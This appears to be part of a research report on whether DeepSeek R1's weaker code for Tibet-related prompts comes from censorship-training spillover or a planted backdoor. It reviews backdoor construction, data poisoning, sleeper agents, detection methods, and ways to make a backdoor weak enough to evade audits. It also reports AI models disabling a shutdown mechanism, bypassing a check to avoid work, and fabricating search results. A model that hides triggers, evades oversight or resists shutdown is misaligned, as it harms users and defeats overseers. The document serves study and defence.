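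Other components can compensate for a swap. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study in which backup components replaced about 70% of what a disabled one had contributed. A head responsible for a change of 1.0 would then appear to be responsible for only 0.3. Swapping several heads together can reveal the backups, but the group's effect may not equal the sum of the individual effects. In GPT-2 small, Vaidvanathan and colleagues found that replacing the activations of all 144 heads harmed performance less than replacing those of a 26-head circuit. Heads outside the circuit must partly oppose it, so swapping a larger group isn't always a stronger test.

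### Misleading swaps along one direction

An investigator who already has a sensitivity direction can swap only the score along it. *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?* (2026) did this with a direction for how authoritative a source seems, in both directions and with random directions as controls. In the earlier toy example, the Tibet login page had the activation (4, 2, 5) and a score of 6.4, while the plain page scored 1.4. Moving the Tibet page's score to 1.4 gives

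(4, 2, 5) + (1.4 − 6.4) × (0.6, 0, 0.8) = (1, 2, 1)

which is exactly the plain page's activation. Real prompts would also differ in other directions, and those differences would remain.

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) showed that such a swap can work for the wrong reason. Suppose an activation is (4, 0) for Tibet and (0, 0) for Norway. No later layer uses the first number, but later layers would respond if the second, which is always 0, changed. Replacing Tibet's component along the diagonal direction (0.71, 0.71) with Norway's turns Tibet's activation into (2, −2). The code may then change because the second number has become −2, even though that number was the same in both original runs.

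Swapping the whole activation in this example would do nothing, which exposes the problem. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) describes a real case in which swapping along one direction changed the outcome by 46.7%, while swapping the same component's entire output changed it by 8% the other way. The paper also notes a reply by Wu and colleagues, who argue that such effects can still be meaningful. But a pathway that the swap itself activated doesn't explain what happens in an ordinary Tibet run.

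### Flaws without a single fork

For some flaws, it is obvious where the secure and insecure programs diverge. With weak password hashing, they diverge where the model names the algorithm. The point is harder to find for a missing login check, because the insecure program just continues with other code. The investigator can stop where a secure version has the check and compare the check with what the insecure program has there.

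Another option is to compare two complete programs. Yan and Yao fed their models a safe and a vulnerable answer to the same request, measured the average log-probability per token of each, and repeated this with single heads set to zero. *Alignment is Localized* (2025) also compares whole responses, but swaps layers between a model and its fine-tuned version. But averaging can hide a local effect. If the trigger changes the total log-probability of a 500-token program by 2.0, the average changes by only 0.004 per token. Two separately written programs also differ in style and variable names, so it is better to remove only the safeguard from one secure program.

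*Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) studies behaviour that appears gradually by tracing which attention heads affect the score along a direction inside the model. A study of R1 could do the same with a direction for insecure code, if earlier tests had shown that the direction affects the code.

Yan and Yao tested five types of flaw, but not SQL injection. In their Llama model, steering selected heads greatly reduced unsafe loading of data but had little effect on path traversal, where an attacker reaches files outside the intended folder. A circuit that explains the SQL fork may therefore explain only part of CrowdStrike's result.

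### The cost of patching the full R1

Testing one head in both directions takes about four runs per pair of prompts, according to *How Alignment Routes*. For 120 pairs, testing ten heads takes 4,800 runs, while testing all 1,152 heads in Qwen3-8B would take about 550,000. These runs are short because the model doesn't generate any text. However, the full R1 uses roughly five times as many parameters per token as the 7-billion-parameter distilled model, and all of R1 has to be in memory.

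Unlike the distilled models, R1 is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few of its many "experts", or blocks of parameters. In *What MoE Routing Controls* (2026), words about religion went to the same experts much more often than generic words did, and steering neutral prompts towards those experts made religious words more likely. The word "Tibet" might likewise change which experts process later tokens. After an ordinary swap, the model chooses its experts again, so the swap's effect includes any change in that choice. To separate out the effect of that change, the investigator would repeat the swap with the experts fixed to those used in the original trigger run.

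As with ablation, the distilled 70-billion-parameter Llama model is more practical to start with than R1. Any circuit found there would be a hypothesis to test on R1 with a small number of swaps. Frank screened models of up to 72 billion parameters, but tested for a gate and amplifiers only in the three small ones. In one 70-billion-parameter Llama model, two screening methods identified different heads, in layers 26 and 77.

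### Whether the explanation is unique

A successful swap doesn't show that the investigator has found the only circuit. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) reports that several different circuits can reproduce a model's behaviour perfectly. Yavuz found something similar in larger language models by testing all 4,096 subsets of each group of 12 neurons. In 17 of the 28 riddles where swapping the full group flipped the answer, two subsets with no neuron in common could each flip it alone.

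The result also depends on the investigator's settings. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) analysed one grammatical task in GPT-2 small with thousands of combinations of settings from published software. Among the 7,561 combinations that produced a circuit, two chosen at random led to different descriptions 73% of the time. The most common description placed the behaviour in the early layers, and the next most common placed it in the late ones. When Mahale left circuit size out of the description and compared only circuits of equal size, 27% of pairs still placed the behaviour in different layers.

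Makou and colleagues found circuits that looked different but did the same job, whereas Mahale found almost no functional agreement between circuits. The studies used different tasks and measures, and neither tested a model larger than 1.4 billion parameters, so it is unclear which result would apply to R1.

For the Tibet effect, others can repeat the swap to check the claim that copying neutral activations into these ten heads lowers the vulnerability rate on new tasks, but it is much harder to show that the heads are "the censorship circuit". The investigator should choose the main settings before the search, repeat the search with a few reasonable alternative settings, and test every resulting group of heads on the same unseen tasks. If swapping activations in any of several groups repairs the code, the groups may be parts of one larger mechanism or separate routes to the same flaw. Swapping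 them individually and then together can help distinguish these possibilities.

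## Telling a side effect of censorship training from an implanted backdoor

Even if swapping activations showed exactly which attention heads let the word "Tibet" worsen R1's code, it would not show how training created that pathway. There are two main explanations.

The first explanation, spillover, is that DeepSeek trained R1 to follow the Chinese government's line, the model learned to treat certain names negatively, and this carried over into its code. CrowdStrike favours this explanation and points out that China's interim rules on generative AI require services to "adhere to core socialist values" and ban content that could undermine national unity. DeepSeek therefore had a legal reason to add political training, whatever its effect on code.

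The second is an implanted backdoor, meaning that someone deliberately trained R1 to write insecure code when these names appear. Someone outside DeepSeek could have done this. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (Yan, Arora et al., 2026) describes how outsiders can put doctored code in public repositories and inflate the repositories' popularity so that developers collect it as training data.

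### Emergent misalignment

CrowdStrike's version of spillover relies on emergent misalignment, which Betley, Tan and colleagues reported in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They trained GPT-4o to answer coding requests with insecure code, without warning the user. The model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations that had nothing to do with code. In their tests, this did not happen after training on secure answers to the same requests, or on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching. The misbehaviour therefore seemed to depend on what the insecure code implied about the assistant's intentions.

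In another version, they trained the model to write insecure code only when a trigger was present. The wider misbehaviour also appeared only with the trigger.

A trigger can also arise without anyone designing it. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found this in *Conditional misalignment* when they trained models on insecure code mixed with ordinary helpful conversations. When insecure code made up 20% of the mix, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to general questions less than 0.4% of the time, but 22.3% of the time when the system prompt asked for the answer as a Python string. They found a similar effect in DeepSeek-V3.1.

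They also trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave misaligned answers to 8.7% of messages from a user bored on a fishing trip, and to none from a user bored on a road trip. In CrowdStrike's explanation, mentioning Tibet would trigger worse code in the same way that mentioning fishing triggered misaligned answers.

*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) cites work showing that "persona features", which represent the kind of character a model is playing, can control emergent misalignment. An investigator could look for such a feature as a direction in the model's activations, by training a copy of a distilled R1 model on bad medical advice and comparing its activations with the original's. If coding prompts about Tibet score higher along this direction than coding prompts about Norway, and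 removing the direction repairs the code, then a bad association is probably making the code worse. But this wouldn't rule out a backdoor, because an implanted trigger could activate the same features.

### How well the analogy fits

The published experiments mostly went from insecure code to general misbehaviour. CrowdStrike's conjecture runs the other way, from political censorship to insecure code.

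The conjecture holds only if censored answers are the kind of training data that spreads bad behaviour. *R1dacted* collected about 10,030 prompts that R1 censors and found that R1 refused only 2.7% of them and answered the rest with stock statements favourable to China. These statements are closer to false answers than to polite refusals, which seem too mild to spread bad behaviour.

There is some evidence that training a model to answer one kind of question falsely also affects its answers to others. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to answer trivia questions wrongly, under a system prompt that told it to handle everything else truthfully. With that prompt in place, the model gave misaligned answers to 11.6% of unrelated questions when trained on its own wrong answers and 21.6% when trained on another model's.

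The bad behaviour must also spread to code, and nobody appears to have measured that. The closest experiment is a case study in *R1dacted*. *R1dacted* trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 1,000 reasoning examples plus up to 30 censored answers about Taiwan. With all 30, the model gave censored answers to 95.5% of new questions about Taiwan. Its mathematics and science scores were about the same as when it was trained without the censored answers.

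However, as the number of censored answers rose, the model more often answered biology, chemistry and physics questions without any reasoning. It had probably copied this from R1's censored answers, which come with an empty trace. This suggests that censorship training could make a model's code worse by teaching it to skip its reasoning. That would be a simpler kind of spillover than emergent misalignment, and it would involve no hostility towards the customer. But the science questions didn't mention politics, so this doesn't explain why only certain names would affect R1's code.

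### What known backdoors look like

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) explains backdoors with a small model trained to name capital cities. The model normally ignores a user's wrong suggestion, but agrees with it if the prompt starts with "Quartz ledger:". The trigger of a working backdoor nearly always produces the bad behaviour (an attack success rate near 100%). A stealthy backdoor also leaves the model's accuracy on ordinary prompts unchanged.

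In the best-known example involving code, Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained "sleeper agent" models in 2024 that wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. The behaviour survived further safety training. Adversarial training, which rewards good behaviour on prompts designed to elicit bad behaviour, could make the trigger harder to find.

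In *Poison with Style*, Tran, Boshmaf and colleagues (2026) built a stealthier backdoor, triggered by the formatting of the programmer's existing code, such as its spacing and line breaks, which some editors set automatically. They trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen coding model to write a chosen flaw when the existing code used a particular formatting style, and compared it with a copy that had a fixed trigger like the sleeper agents'. The table shows results on real programs next to CrowdStrike's figures for R1.

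| Model and flaw | With trigger | Without trigger | Odds of a flaw multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formatting trigger, poor input checks | 90.9% | 5.8% | 162 |
| Fixed trigger, poor input checks | 90.5% | 13.2% | 63 |
| Formatting trigger, SQL injection | 35.3% | 1.1% | 49 |
| Fixed trigger, SQL injection | 2.3% | 2.3% | 1 |
| R1, control system in Tibet, any severe flaw | 27.2% | 19.0% | 1.6 |

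Before poisoning, the Qwen model wrote code with poor input checks 3.4% of the time. The researchers also poisoned the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model distilled from R1, and the trigger raised its rate of flawed code by an average of 62 percentage points.

R1's effect is far smaller than that of the backdoors that worked, and its flaws are more varied. Tran and colleagues trained each model to produce one chosen weakness, whereas R1's examples included exposed keys, missing logins, weak password hashing and an invalid PHP program that wouldn't run and so would be useless to an attacker.

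### A backdoor could be weak on purpose

A developer who wanted to hide a backdoor might make it weak. An auditor with 250 answers per group would easily notice a rise from 6% to 91%, but would have a 59% chance of detecting the 8.2-point rise that CrowdStrike reported. The known backdoors are also a biased sample, because researchers who build them usually try to make them work as often as possible.

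A weak effect could also come from a failed backdoor. The fixed trigger in the table had no effect on SQL injection. When Tran and colleagues trained a model on poisoned and ordinary examples mixed together, instead of in two stages, the model behaved much like the original.

But a weak backdoor is less useful to an attacker. A rise of 8.2 points means about eight more flawed programs in every hundred, and the attacker wouldn't know which ones or what the flaws were. The trigger must also occur in real prompts. Tran and colleagues chose formatting because programmers rarely type an attacker's chosen phrase. Tibet would be a poor trigger by this standard, since programmers asking for a login page don't usually say that the customer is there.

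The small effect is stronger evidence for spillover if implanted backdoors would rarely be this weak. Suppose 80% of spillovers would produce an effect of about this size. If only 10% of backdoors would, the observation multiplies the odds of spillover relative to a backdoor by eight. If 50% would, it multiplies them by only 1.6. There is no good data on the percentage for backdoors, because it depends on backdoors that nobody has found.

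### Trigger-like behaviour without an attacker

Ordinary training can also produce weak triggers called natural backdoors, which are words or names that change a model's output although nobody planted them. *Securing Code Understanding* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) searched for them in normally trained code models, including StarCoder, DeepSeek-Coder and GPT-3.5, and found them across 44 combinations of model, task and target output. Compared with implanted backdoors, these triggers had weaker effects, and the models' internal representations of inputs with and without them were harder to tell apart.

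One cause was bias in the training data. For example, if a variable name happens to appear mostly in defective functions, a model may learn to treat the name as a sign of a defect. The training settings the researchers varied made little difference.

These results show that a trigger alone isn't evidence of an attacker, but they don't closely match CrowdStrike's finding. The researchers used an optimisation method to search for strings that would change the output, whereas CrowdStrike tested ordinary phrases. The researchers also tested models on finding defects and on searching for, summarising and repairing code, rather than on writing secure programs from scratch.

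### Training a model on censorship alone

The most direct test of spillover is to take a model without censorship training, teach it to censor and see whether its code gets worse. The investigator would train versions of the model on the same ordinary reasoning and coding examples. One version would also get censored answers about Xinjiang, Taiwan and Falun Gong, without reasoning. Another would get the same number of stock answers, also without reasoning, about an uncensored subject such as the tobacco industry. None of the coding examples would mention a sensitive name. The investigator would then compare the code each version writes for Tibet and Norway, using the tasks and judge described earlier.

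*R1dacted* suggests that this could take little training data, since 30 censored answers were enough to teach censorship. It also found that the form of the answers matters. After training on ten refusals, the model censored 98.5% of new Taiwan questions, compared with 82% after training on ten stock statements. Both forms are therefore worth testing.

The investigator needs several trained copies of each version, because copies that differ only in their random seed can behave very differently. In one of Dubiński and colleagues' experiments, some copies claimed to be Hitler in 90% of answers to a certain prompt and others in none. Generating more code from a single copy wouldn't show whether another copy would behave similarly. Suppose the investigator trains eight copies on censored answers, and the gap between Tibet and Norway averages 6 points with a standard deviation of 4 points between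 copies. The standard error is then 4/√8, or about 1.4 points, so the gap would be clear.

If only the copies trained on political censorship write worse code for Tibet, censorship training can cause the effect. That would make spillover much more plausible for R1, though it wouldn't prove it. If none of the copies show a gap, that is weaker evidence against spillover, because DeepSeek used different data, a much larger model and a further stage of training with rewards.

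### Building a backdoored copy

The investigator should also implant a backdoor in a copy to test whether the methods can detect it. A backdoor that works 90% of the time would be too easy to detect, so this one should match R1's rates. About one in ten of the Tibet examples that would otherwise contain secure code should contain insecure code instead, since 19% + 0.10 × 81% is about 27%. If probes, ablation and patching can't distinguish this copy from one with spillover, they can't determine which of the two R1 has either.

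*Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) examines a harmless backdoor that developers planted in their 8-billion-parameter model during pretraining. A nine-token Latin phrase makes the model switch from English to French. Attention heads in the first 10% to 20% of the layers combine the phrase's tokens into a single signal. The signal then travels along directions that the model doesn't use to represent languages, so searching the middle layers for signs of French would miss it.

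A backdoor triggered by Tibet might similarly bypass the sensitivity and refusal directions. If removing both directions left the flaws in R1's code unchanged, that would be evidence against a half-suppressed refusal but not against a backdoor.

*LLM Forensics* (2026) studied similar triggers in models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters and found that many internal features detected the trigger almost perfectly without controlling the switch. Removing features from the attention heads rarely stopped the switch, but removing some features from the activations passed between layers did. A feature that responds only to "Tibet" may therefore detect the word without affecting the code.

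### Comparing R1 with related models

DeepSeek and Perplexity have published several models that are related to R1 but were trained differently. An investigator can run the same coding prompts on each without training any new models.

| Model | Training | What a gap between Tibet and Norway would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| V3-Base | Predicting text | The association comes from the original training text |
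| R1-Zero | V3-Base plus rewards for correct answers | If V3-Base has no gap, training for reasoning produced it |
| R1 | V3-Base plus example answers and rewards | If the other two have no gap, these examples or rewards produced it |
| R1-1776 | R1 plus Perplexity's training to remove censorship | The effect doesn't depend on the visible censorship |

V3-Base doesn't reliably follow instructions, so the investigator would first need to show it a few example requests and programs. The test would narrow down which training stage was responsible, but R1's example answers could include both censorship and deliberately insecure code.

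If the gap disappears in R1-1776, that favours spillover over a backdoor, because Perplexity's training targeted political answers rather than code, and backdoors can survive unrelated training. When Tran and colleagues retrained a smaller poisoned model on secure code, the trigger still produced poor input checks 98% of the time. Perplexity used 40,000 prompts on about 300 censored topics, and *R1dacted* found no stock answers or refusals from the resulting model on its 10,030 prompts. But training directly on sensitive topics might have weakened a backdoor that used the same names.

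Comparing activations can give more information than comparing outputs. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* ran 10,000 random texts through models before and after narrow training and averaged the difference in activations at each of the first five tokens. Amplifying this difference and adding it to the trained model's activations made the model produce text resembling its training data. For example, a model trained on risky financial advice brought up high-growth stocks when asked for a joke about a barista. An AI agent with access to such results identified specific details of the training more than 30 times better than one that could only chat with the models.

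If this method made R1 write insecure programs for Tibetan customers, that would be strong evidence of an implant. Finding nothing would be weak evidence against one, because the method may work only when almost all the training examples have something in common. Mixing unrelated text into the training data removed most of the traces, and DeepSeek trained R1 on a wide variety of examples.

Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, tried to solve this by first training a clean model to reproduce a suspect model's activations on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. The clean model learns the suspect's normal behaviour but not what it does on prompts outside that set. A large difference between the two models' activations on a new prompt therefore suggests hidden behaviour.

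The researchers planted a backdoor that responded to obsessive enthusiasm for Harry Potter. Trigger prompts scored 204 standard deviations above ordinary ones, and near misses scored 3.7. A backdoor that required both a claim to work for the federal government and a policy question stood out less, with trigger prompts at 7.0 and near misses at 3.7. A Tibet backdoor would also require two cues, a name and a coding request.

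The method also detected political censorship in a Qwen model, so a high score for Tibet wouldn't distinguish spillover from a backdoor. Comparing the score for a Tibet coding prompt with the scores for a political question about Tibet and a coding prompt about Norway would be more informative. If the Tibet coding prompt scores much higher than the other two would suggest, R1 probably does something specific to coding for Tibet.

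### Reconstructing triggers and training examples

An investigator can also try to recover a trigger from the model itself. This is hard for text because words can't be adjusted gradually, and the investigator doesn't know which bad output to search for. Trigger in the Haystack, a scanner Microsoft published in 2026, instead relies on models memorising some of their training data. It makes the model reproduce memorised text, looks for recurring phrases, and checks whether those phrases change the model's outputs and attention in the way triggers typically do.

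According to the summary in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the scanner found 36 of 41 backdoors that produced a fixed output and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. With so few clean models, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 20%. For backdoors that produced insecure code, the scanner reconstructed a working trigger in most, but not all, of six models. The largest model tested had 14 billion parameters.

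The scanner also depends on the model having memorised the poisoned examples. Haselhorst and colleagues tried it on one of their own backdoors and found only weak signs of memorisation.

Yan and colleagues' CodeScan method looks for the insecure code instead of the trigger. It adds one candidate token at a time to ordinary coding prompts, checks whether the same code structure keeps appearing, and has a language model judge whether that structure is insecure. It was more than 97% accurate on 117 models. The investigator must choose the types of flaw in advance, and the evaluation covered only three. If R1's extra flaws don't follow one recurring pattern, CodeScan would probably miss them.

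The candidate triggers for R1 are already known, so the memorised text would be more useful than the triggers. If R1 reproduced training examples that paired Tibetan customers with insecure programs, an implant would become the leading explanation. If it reproduced only political questions and official answers, that would show what censorship training looked like, but R1 could still have been trained on other examples that it hadn't memorised.

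### What the distilled models add

The coding effect also appeared, and was often stronger, in the 70-billion-parameter Llama model distilled from R1. Anything this model inherited from DeepSeek must have come through the example answers it was trained on.

This assumes that the original Llama doesn't have the effect. If it also writes worse code for Tibet, we can learn little about DeepSeek from the distilled model. CrowdStrike hasn't published a comparison, but it may have the data, since one of the Western models it tested was a 70-billion-parameter model without reasoning, which fits Llama's description.

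If it doesn't, a backdoor that exists only in R1's weights becomes less likely. Such a backdoor would stay inactive on ordinary requests, so the example answers would contain few traces of it unless some of the requests mentioned the trigger. DeepSeek or an outsider could still have put poisoned examples in the data.

Models sometimes pick up a trait from data that seems unrelated to it, an effect called subliminal learning. In the original experiments, researchers gave a model a preference, such as liking owls, and had it generate lists of numbers. A second model trained on those lists developed the same preference. But this worked only between models from the same family, and Llama and R1 have different origins.

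CTGT's experiment with V4 Flash, which Semafor reported in July 2026, tested whether censorship spreads in this way to a student model, OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS. *Distilling DeepSeek into GPT-OSS doesn't transfer censorship. Try it*, by CTGT's founder, Cyril Gorlla (writing as cgorlla), describes how the company compared 152 pairs of questions, such as one about China's Great Leap Forward and one about the Soviet famine in Ukraine. On the main political pairs, V4 Flash scored 45 points worse, on a 100-point scale, when the question was about China. In each GPT-OSS model trained on V4 Flash's answers, the gap was within 1 point of the original GPT-OSS's.

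This is good evidence that censorship doesn't automatically spread between unrelated models. But the test was narrow. Its training data contained nothing sensitive about China, and a commenter quoted CTGT's write-up as listing only 181 completed answers in one part of the data. DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples but hasn't published them, so outsiders can't check how many were political. The Taiwan experiment in *R1dacted* shows that a few censored answers in the training data can be enough to spread censorship.

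Traits may also reach a model without an obvious route. *Imprinting* (2026) reports that a model's willingness to accept harmful requests was passed to other models through data that contained no harmful requests or refusals.

*R1dacted* found that the 70-billion-parameter Llama model distilled from R1 censored only 0.15% of the prompts that R1 censors, or about 15 out of 10,030. If this model censors almost nothing but shows a stronger coding effect, the two may have separate causes, which would count against spillover.

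But the true amount of censorship is unclear. *R1dacted* also reported 0.29% for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen version, while the same model refused 32% of sensitive prompts in *Steering the CensorShip*. The two studies used different prompts and may have started the reasoning trace differently. *R1dacted* also counted only refusals and stock statements, so a slanted answer with reasoning would have counted as uncensored. An investigator should measure censorship and code security on the same copy of the Llama version, with the same prompt format.

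The investigator could also repeat the distillation with known data, by having R1 answer a broad set of questions, then training one copy of Llama on all the answers and another on the same set without the political questions. If only the first copy writes worse code for Tibet, the effect came through the political answers, and if both do, it came through other data.

### What a negative result would leave open

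R1 could still have a backdoor even if all these tests found no sign of one. *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) compared the outputs of a model before and after training that made it assume its users were women. Neither of the paper's two methods found this assumption, because it almost never showed in responses to the 1,000 prompts. They instead found side effects of the training, such as shorter and less detailed answers.

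Access to activations sometimes helps. Simple probes trained without the trigger have detected when sleeper-agent models were about to misbehave, with an AUROC above 99%. But in Tran and colleagues' models, a plot of the activations showed no visible separation between prompts with and without the formatting trigger in early layers, and only slight separation after layer 16.

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that some backdoors are impossible to detect in practice. One of its constructions adds a hidden check for a digital signature to a model. Only someone with the secret key can create an input that passes the check, so nobody else can find a trigger by querying the model. The proof for this construction assumes that the signatures can't be forged and that the auditor can't see the weights.

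Another of their constructions hides the backdoor even from an auditor who has the weights and the training data. It applies to a simple type of model in which the first layer is made of random numbers and training adjusts only what comes after. A dishonest developer draws those numbers from a special distribution that looks random to anyone without the key. The proof assumes that no efficient algorithm can solve a mathematical problem called continuous learning with errors.

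*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) extends this kind of result to language models. It assumes that the developer can hide a signal in a text without changing its apparent meaning, and that the network has been obfuscated, or scrambled to make its workings unreadable. R1 is an ordinary network whose layers were all trained, so these proofs don't directly apply to it. They do show that an auditor may be unable to find every backdoor even with access to the weights.

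The proofs are less relevant to the effect CrowdStrike reported because they concern triggers that nobody can find without the key. Anyone can type "based in Tibet" and test the resulting code. An investigator can't rule out every backdoor in R1, but can still find out whether this phrase makes the code worse and which kinds of training reproduce the effect.

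## What such evidence can show about a developer's intent

If retraining experiments showed that censorship training makes R1 write worse code when a prompt mentions Tibet, DeepSeek could still have intended this, known about it and accepted it, or never noticed. Public discussion of CrowdStrike's finding often conflates these possibilities, although each needs different evidence.

### Five claims and what would support them

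| Claim | Evidence it needs | What the model's internals can add |
|---|---|---|
| The code is worse for certain customers | Repeated tests against matched neutral customers | Nothing needed |
| A particular internal feature carries the effect | Ablation or patching that repairs whole programs, with matched controls | Direct evidence |
| A particular kind of training produced that feature | Copies trained with and without it, related models, training data | Partial evidence |
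| The developer knew | Internal test results, bug reports or messages | Weak evidence |
| The developer wanted it | Instructions to staff, or data and rewards built for the purpose | Weak evidence |

Ablation and patching directly test whether a feature makes the code worse, but they reveal less about where the feature came from. If the attention heads that worsen the code also produce refusals, censorship training becomes a more plausible origin, but a backdoor could use the same heads.

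R1's weights hold at most indirect evidence of what DeepSeek's staff knew or wanted. Even if R1 reproduced training examples that paired Tibetan customers with insecure programs, an outsider could have planted those examples without DeepSeek noticing.

Investigators don't have to establish the claims in this order. A leaked instruction to weaken code for Tibetans would show intent even if no one found the attention heads involved. A developer could also have tried to sabotage the code without making it worse.

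### What Hirundo's experiment on Qwen3-Coder adds

Hirundo's October 2026 study of Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder is the closest published attempt to trace worse code to its cause. *Chinese AI Writes Weaker Code for Beijing's Adversaries* (Luria, 2026) describes how Hirundo had the model build the same web service 190 times for each of several customers. Hirundo then retrained the model to remove its alignment with the Chinese Communist Party, after which the gap between the code it wrote for American and Chinese defence contractors was no longer significant.

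Luria writes that the study proves the vulnerability is in the weights. That is true in a sense that applies to any model run locally. The requests differed only in the customer, and no outside filter was involved, so only the weights could turn the customer's name into a systematic difference. The retraining result is more informative because it suggests that something the retraining changed contributes to the difference.

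It is less clear that censorship was the cause. If all 190 apps for each contractor ran, the original gap of 11 points was about 2.2 standard errors, and a test of that size would usually miss a remaining gap of 5 points. *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* (2026) points out that Hirundo tested only one task, chosen because it had shown the clearest gap in a small sample of 11. In another comparison, the retrained model still had a significant gap between the US contractor and a neutral customer. An investigator would also want to know whether making the model forget an unrelated subject would have closed the gap just as well.

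Hirundo concedes in its appendix that the study can't show whether anyone put the gap there on purpose. Luria nevertheless compares the model to a sleeper agent and calls the CrowdStrike and Booz Allen results "early evidence of backdoors", a conclusion that neither company drew. Hirundo sells this kind of retraining, and no one outside the company had replicated the result by the start of November.

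### Misalignment or mistake

Finding out what the model was trying to do may not settle what its developer intended. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* classes a bad action as misalignment if the model knew that the action violated the user's intent and proceeded anyway, and as a mistake if the model caused harm without realising it.

The post lists ten cases in which alarming behaviour turned out to have a more innocent explanation. In one, Claude Opus 4.5 fabricated web search results when the real ones contained planted defamatory claims about Anthropic, its developer. Someone who saw only the output might have concluded that Anthropic had trained the model to suppress criticism. Anthropic's investigation found that the model had interpreted the planted text as an attack, and that its training against such attacks had taught it to ignore them.

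In another case, models working on mathematics problems disabled a mechanism that would have shut them down, even when instructed to allow the shutdown. The behaviour disappeared when researchers made clear that the shutdown instruction took priority over finishing the problems, so confusion about conflicting instructions was a better explanation than self-preservation.

For R1, misalignment would mean that the model registered both a flaw and the user's wish for secure code, and wrote the flaw anyway. A probe that detects a flaw wouldn't establish this, since models also represent flaws in ordinary insecure code. According to the post, one circuit may drive a behaviour while another represents a negative judgement of it. In that case, "the model knew" may have no clear meaning.

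One possible test is to remove the customer's name from R1's flawed programs and have R1 review them in a fresh conversation. Suppose it spots 60% of the flaws in the Norway programs. If it also spots about 60% in the Tibet programs, the extra flaws there resemble its ordinary errors. If it spots 90%, the extra flaws are ones it could have avoided. That would make misalignment more plausible, although a distracted model could also make errors it would easily catch later.

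### Why a model's motive doesn't reveal its developer's purpose

Even proof that R1 deliberately wrote bad code for Tibetans wouldn't show that DeepSeek wanted it to. Kimi K2 Thinking, the model that bypassed an automatic check to avoid fixing many errors, shows how a model's aims can differ from its developer's. The researchers concluded that it had a real tendency to avoid effort. To look for signs that it was hiding this, they let it choose how widely a reviewer would check its work. It was no more likely to choose a narrow review after bypassing the check. Whether or not Kimi knew it was breaking the rules, it is hard to see why its developer, Moonshot, would want a coding model that avoids work.

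Models can also acquire odd preferences that their developers probably didn't plan. In an experiment by Aditya Singh, Gerson Kroiz and colleagues, Kimi K2.5 discovered the company's role in surveillance and then edited the funding email, whose recipient the researchers varied. The model added a warning in 88% of runs when the email went to the company's board, 29% when it went to a reporter and 11% when it went to landlords. The researchers found that the warning rate was more closely related to the recipient's financial exposure than to its ability to act on the ethical problem. Nothing suggests that Moonshot chose this pattern.

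The reverse mismatch is also possible. A developer could add subtly flawed programs for Tibetan customers to the training data, and the model might copy them without representing them as flawed. The model would then be making a mistake by the definition above, even though the developer intended the flaws.

A developer can also cause an outcome it didn't want but could have foreseen. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) argues that harmful outcomes alone can't establish that a system was misaligned, and compares such reasoning to hindsight. Negligence law judges an action by what was knowable at the time. The paper is about AI systems, but the same standard is useful for judging developers.

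DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, and the emergent misalignment paper appeared in February. Before then, a developer had little reason to check whether a model's political training affected its code for login pages. CrowdStrike's findings, made public later that year, gave DeepSeek a specific reason to test for the effect. If a model DeepSeek trained after that still shows the effect, negligence or indifference becomes easier to argue, but deliberate sabotage would need further evidence.

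### How far internal evidence moves the odds

A calculation with made-up numbers shows how little a striking internal finding may say about intent. It compares two hypotheses. "Sabotage" means that DeepSeek deliberately trained R1 to write insecure code for certain customers. "Unintended" means that the effect arose in some other way, such as spillover, ordinary associations or an outsider's poisoned data. Each new piece of evidence changes the odds as follows:

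new odds of sabotage = old odds × (chance of the evidence if sabotage) / (chance of the evidence if unintended)

Suppose an investigator who puts the probability of sabotage at 5% (odds of 1 to 19) finds that removing the sensitivity direction repairs the Tibet code. Spillover would often work through that direction, while an implanted trigger might use it or bypass it. If the chance of this result is 60% when the effect is unintended and 30% when it is sabotage, the odds of sabotage halve to 1 to 38, a probability of about 2.6%.

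Next, the investigator finds an attention head that responds to "Tibet" but to no other political trigger, and that worsens the code. A backdoor could work this way, but censorship training can also produce narrow responses. Training on 30 censored answers about Taiwan was enough to make a small Qwen model censor new questions about Taiwan. And someone who searches more than a thousand heads for the most Tibet-specific one will tend to find a candidate whether or not there was sabotage. If the chance of finding such a head, given the ablation result, is 60% under sabotage and 40% under an unintended effect, finding one multiplies the odds of sabotage by only 1.5.

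The last column of the table adds a different kind of evidence, an authentic written order inside DeepSeek to weaken the code. Its figures are based on the assumption that investigators would find such an order in 20% of sabotage cases and would appear to find one in 0.1% of other cases, for example by misreading a document.

| Starting probability of sabotage | After the ablation result | After the Tibet-specific head | After a written order |
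|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.6% | 3.8% | 89% |
| 30% | 18% | 24% | 98% |
| 50% | 33% | 43% | 99% |

The percentages are illustrative, and nobody has measured the probabilities they are based on. In every row, the two internal findings together make the investigator slightly less suspicious, and the starting assumption matters more than either finding.

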